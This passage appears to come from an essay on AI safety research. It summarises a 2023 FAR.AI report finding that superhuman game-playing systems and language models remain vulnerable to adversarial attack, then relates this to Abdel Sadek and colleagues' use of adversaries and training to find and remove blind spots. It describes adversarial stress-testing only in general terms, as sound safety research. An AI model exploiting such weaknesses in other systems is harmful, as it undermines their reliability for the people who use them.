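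*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, disputes the common assumption that models will naturally become robust in the worst case as they become more capable. Superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and more general language models were still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Worst-case performance might therefore continue to lag behind average performance.

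This evidence is partly encouraging for Abdel Sadek and colleagues, because it shows that adversaries can find serious weaknesses in systems that outplay any human. But their approach also needs training to remove those weaknesses, and the blind spots in their own small mazes show that training doesn't always succeed.
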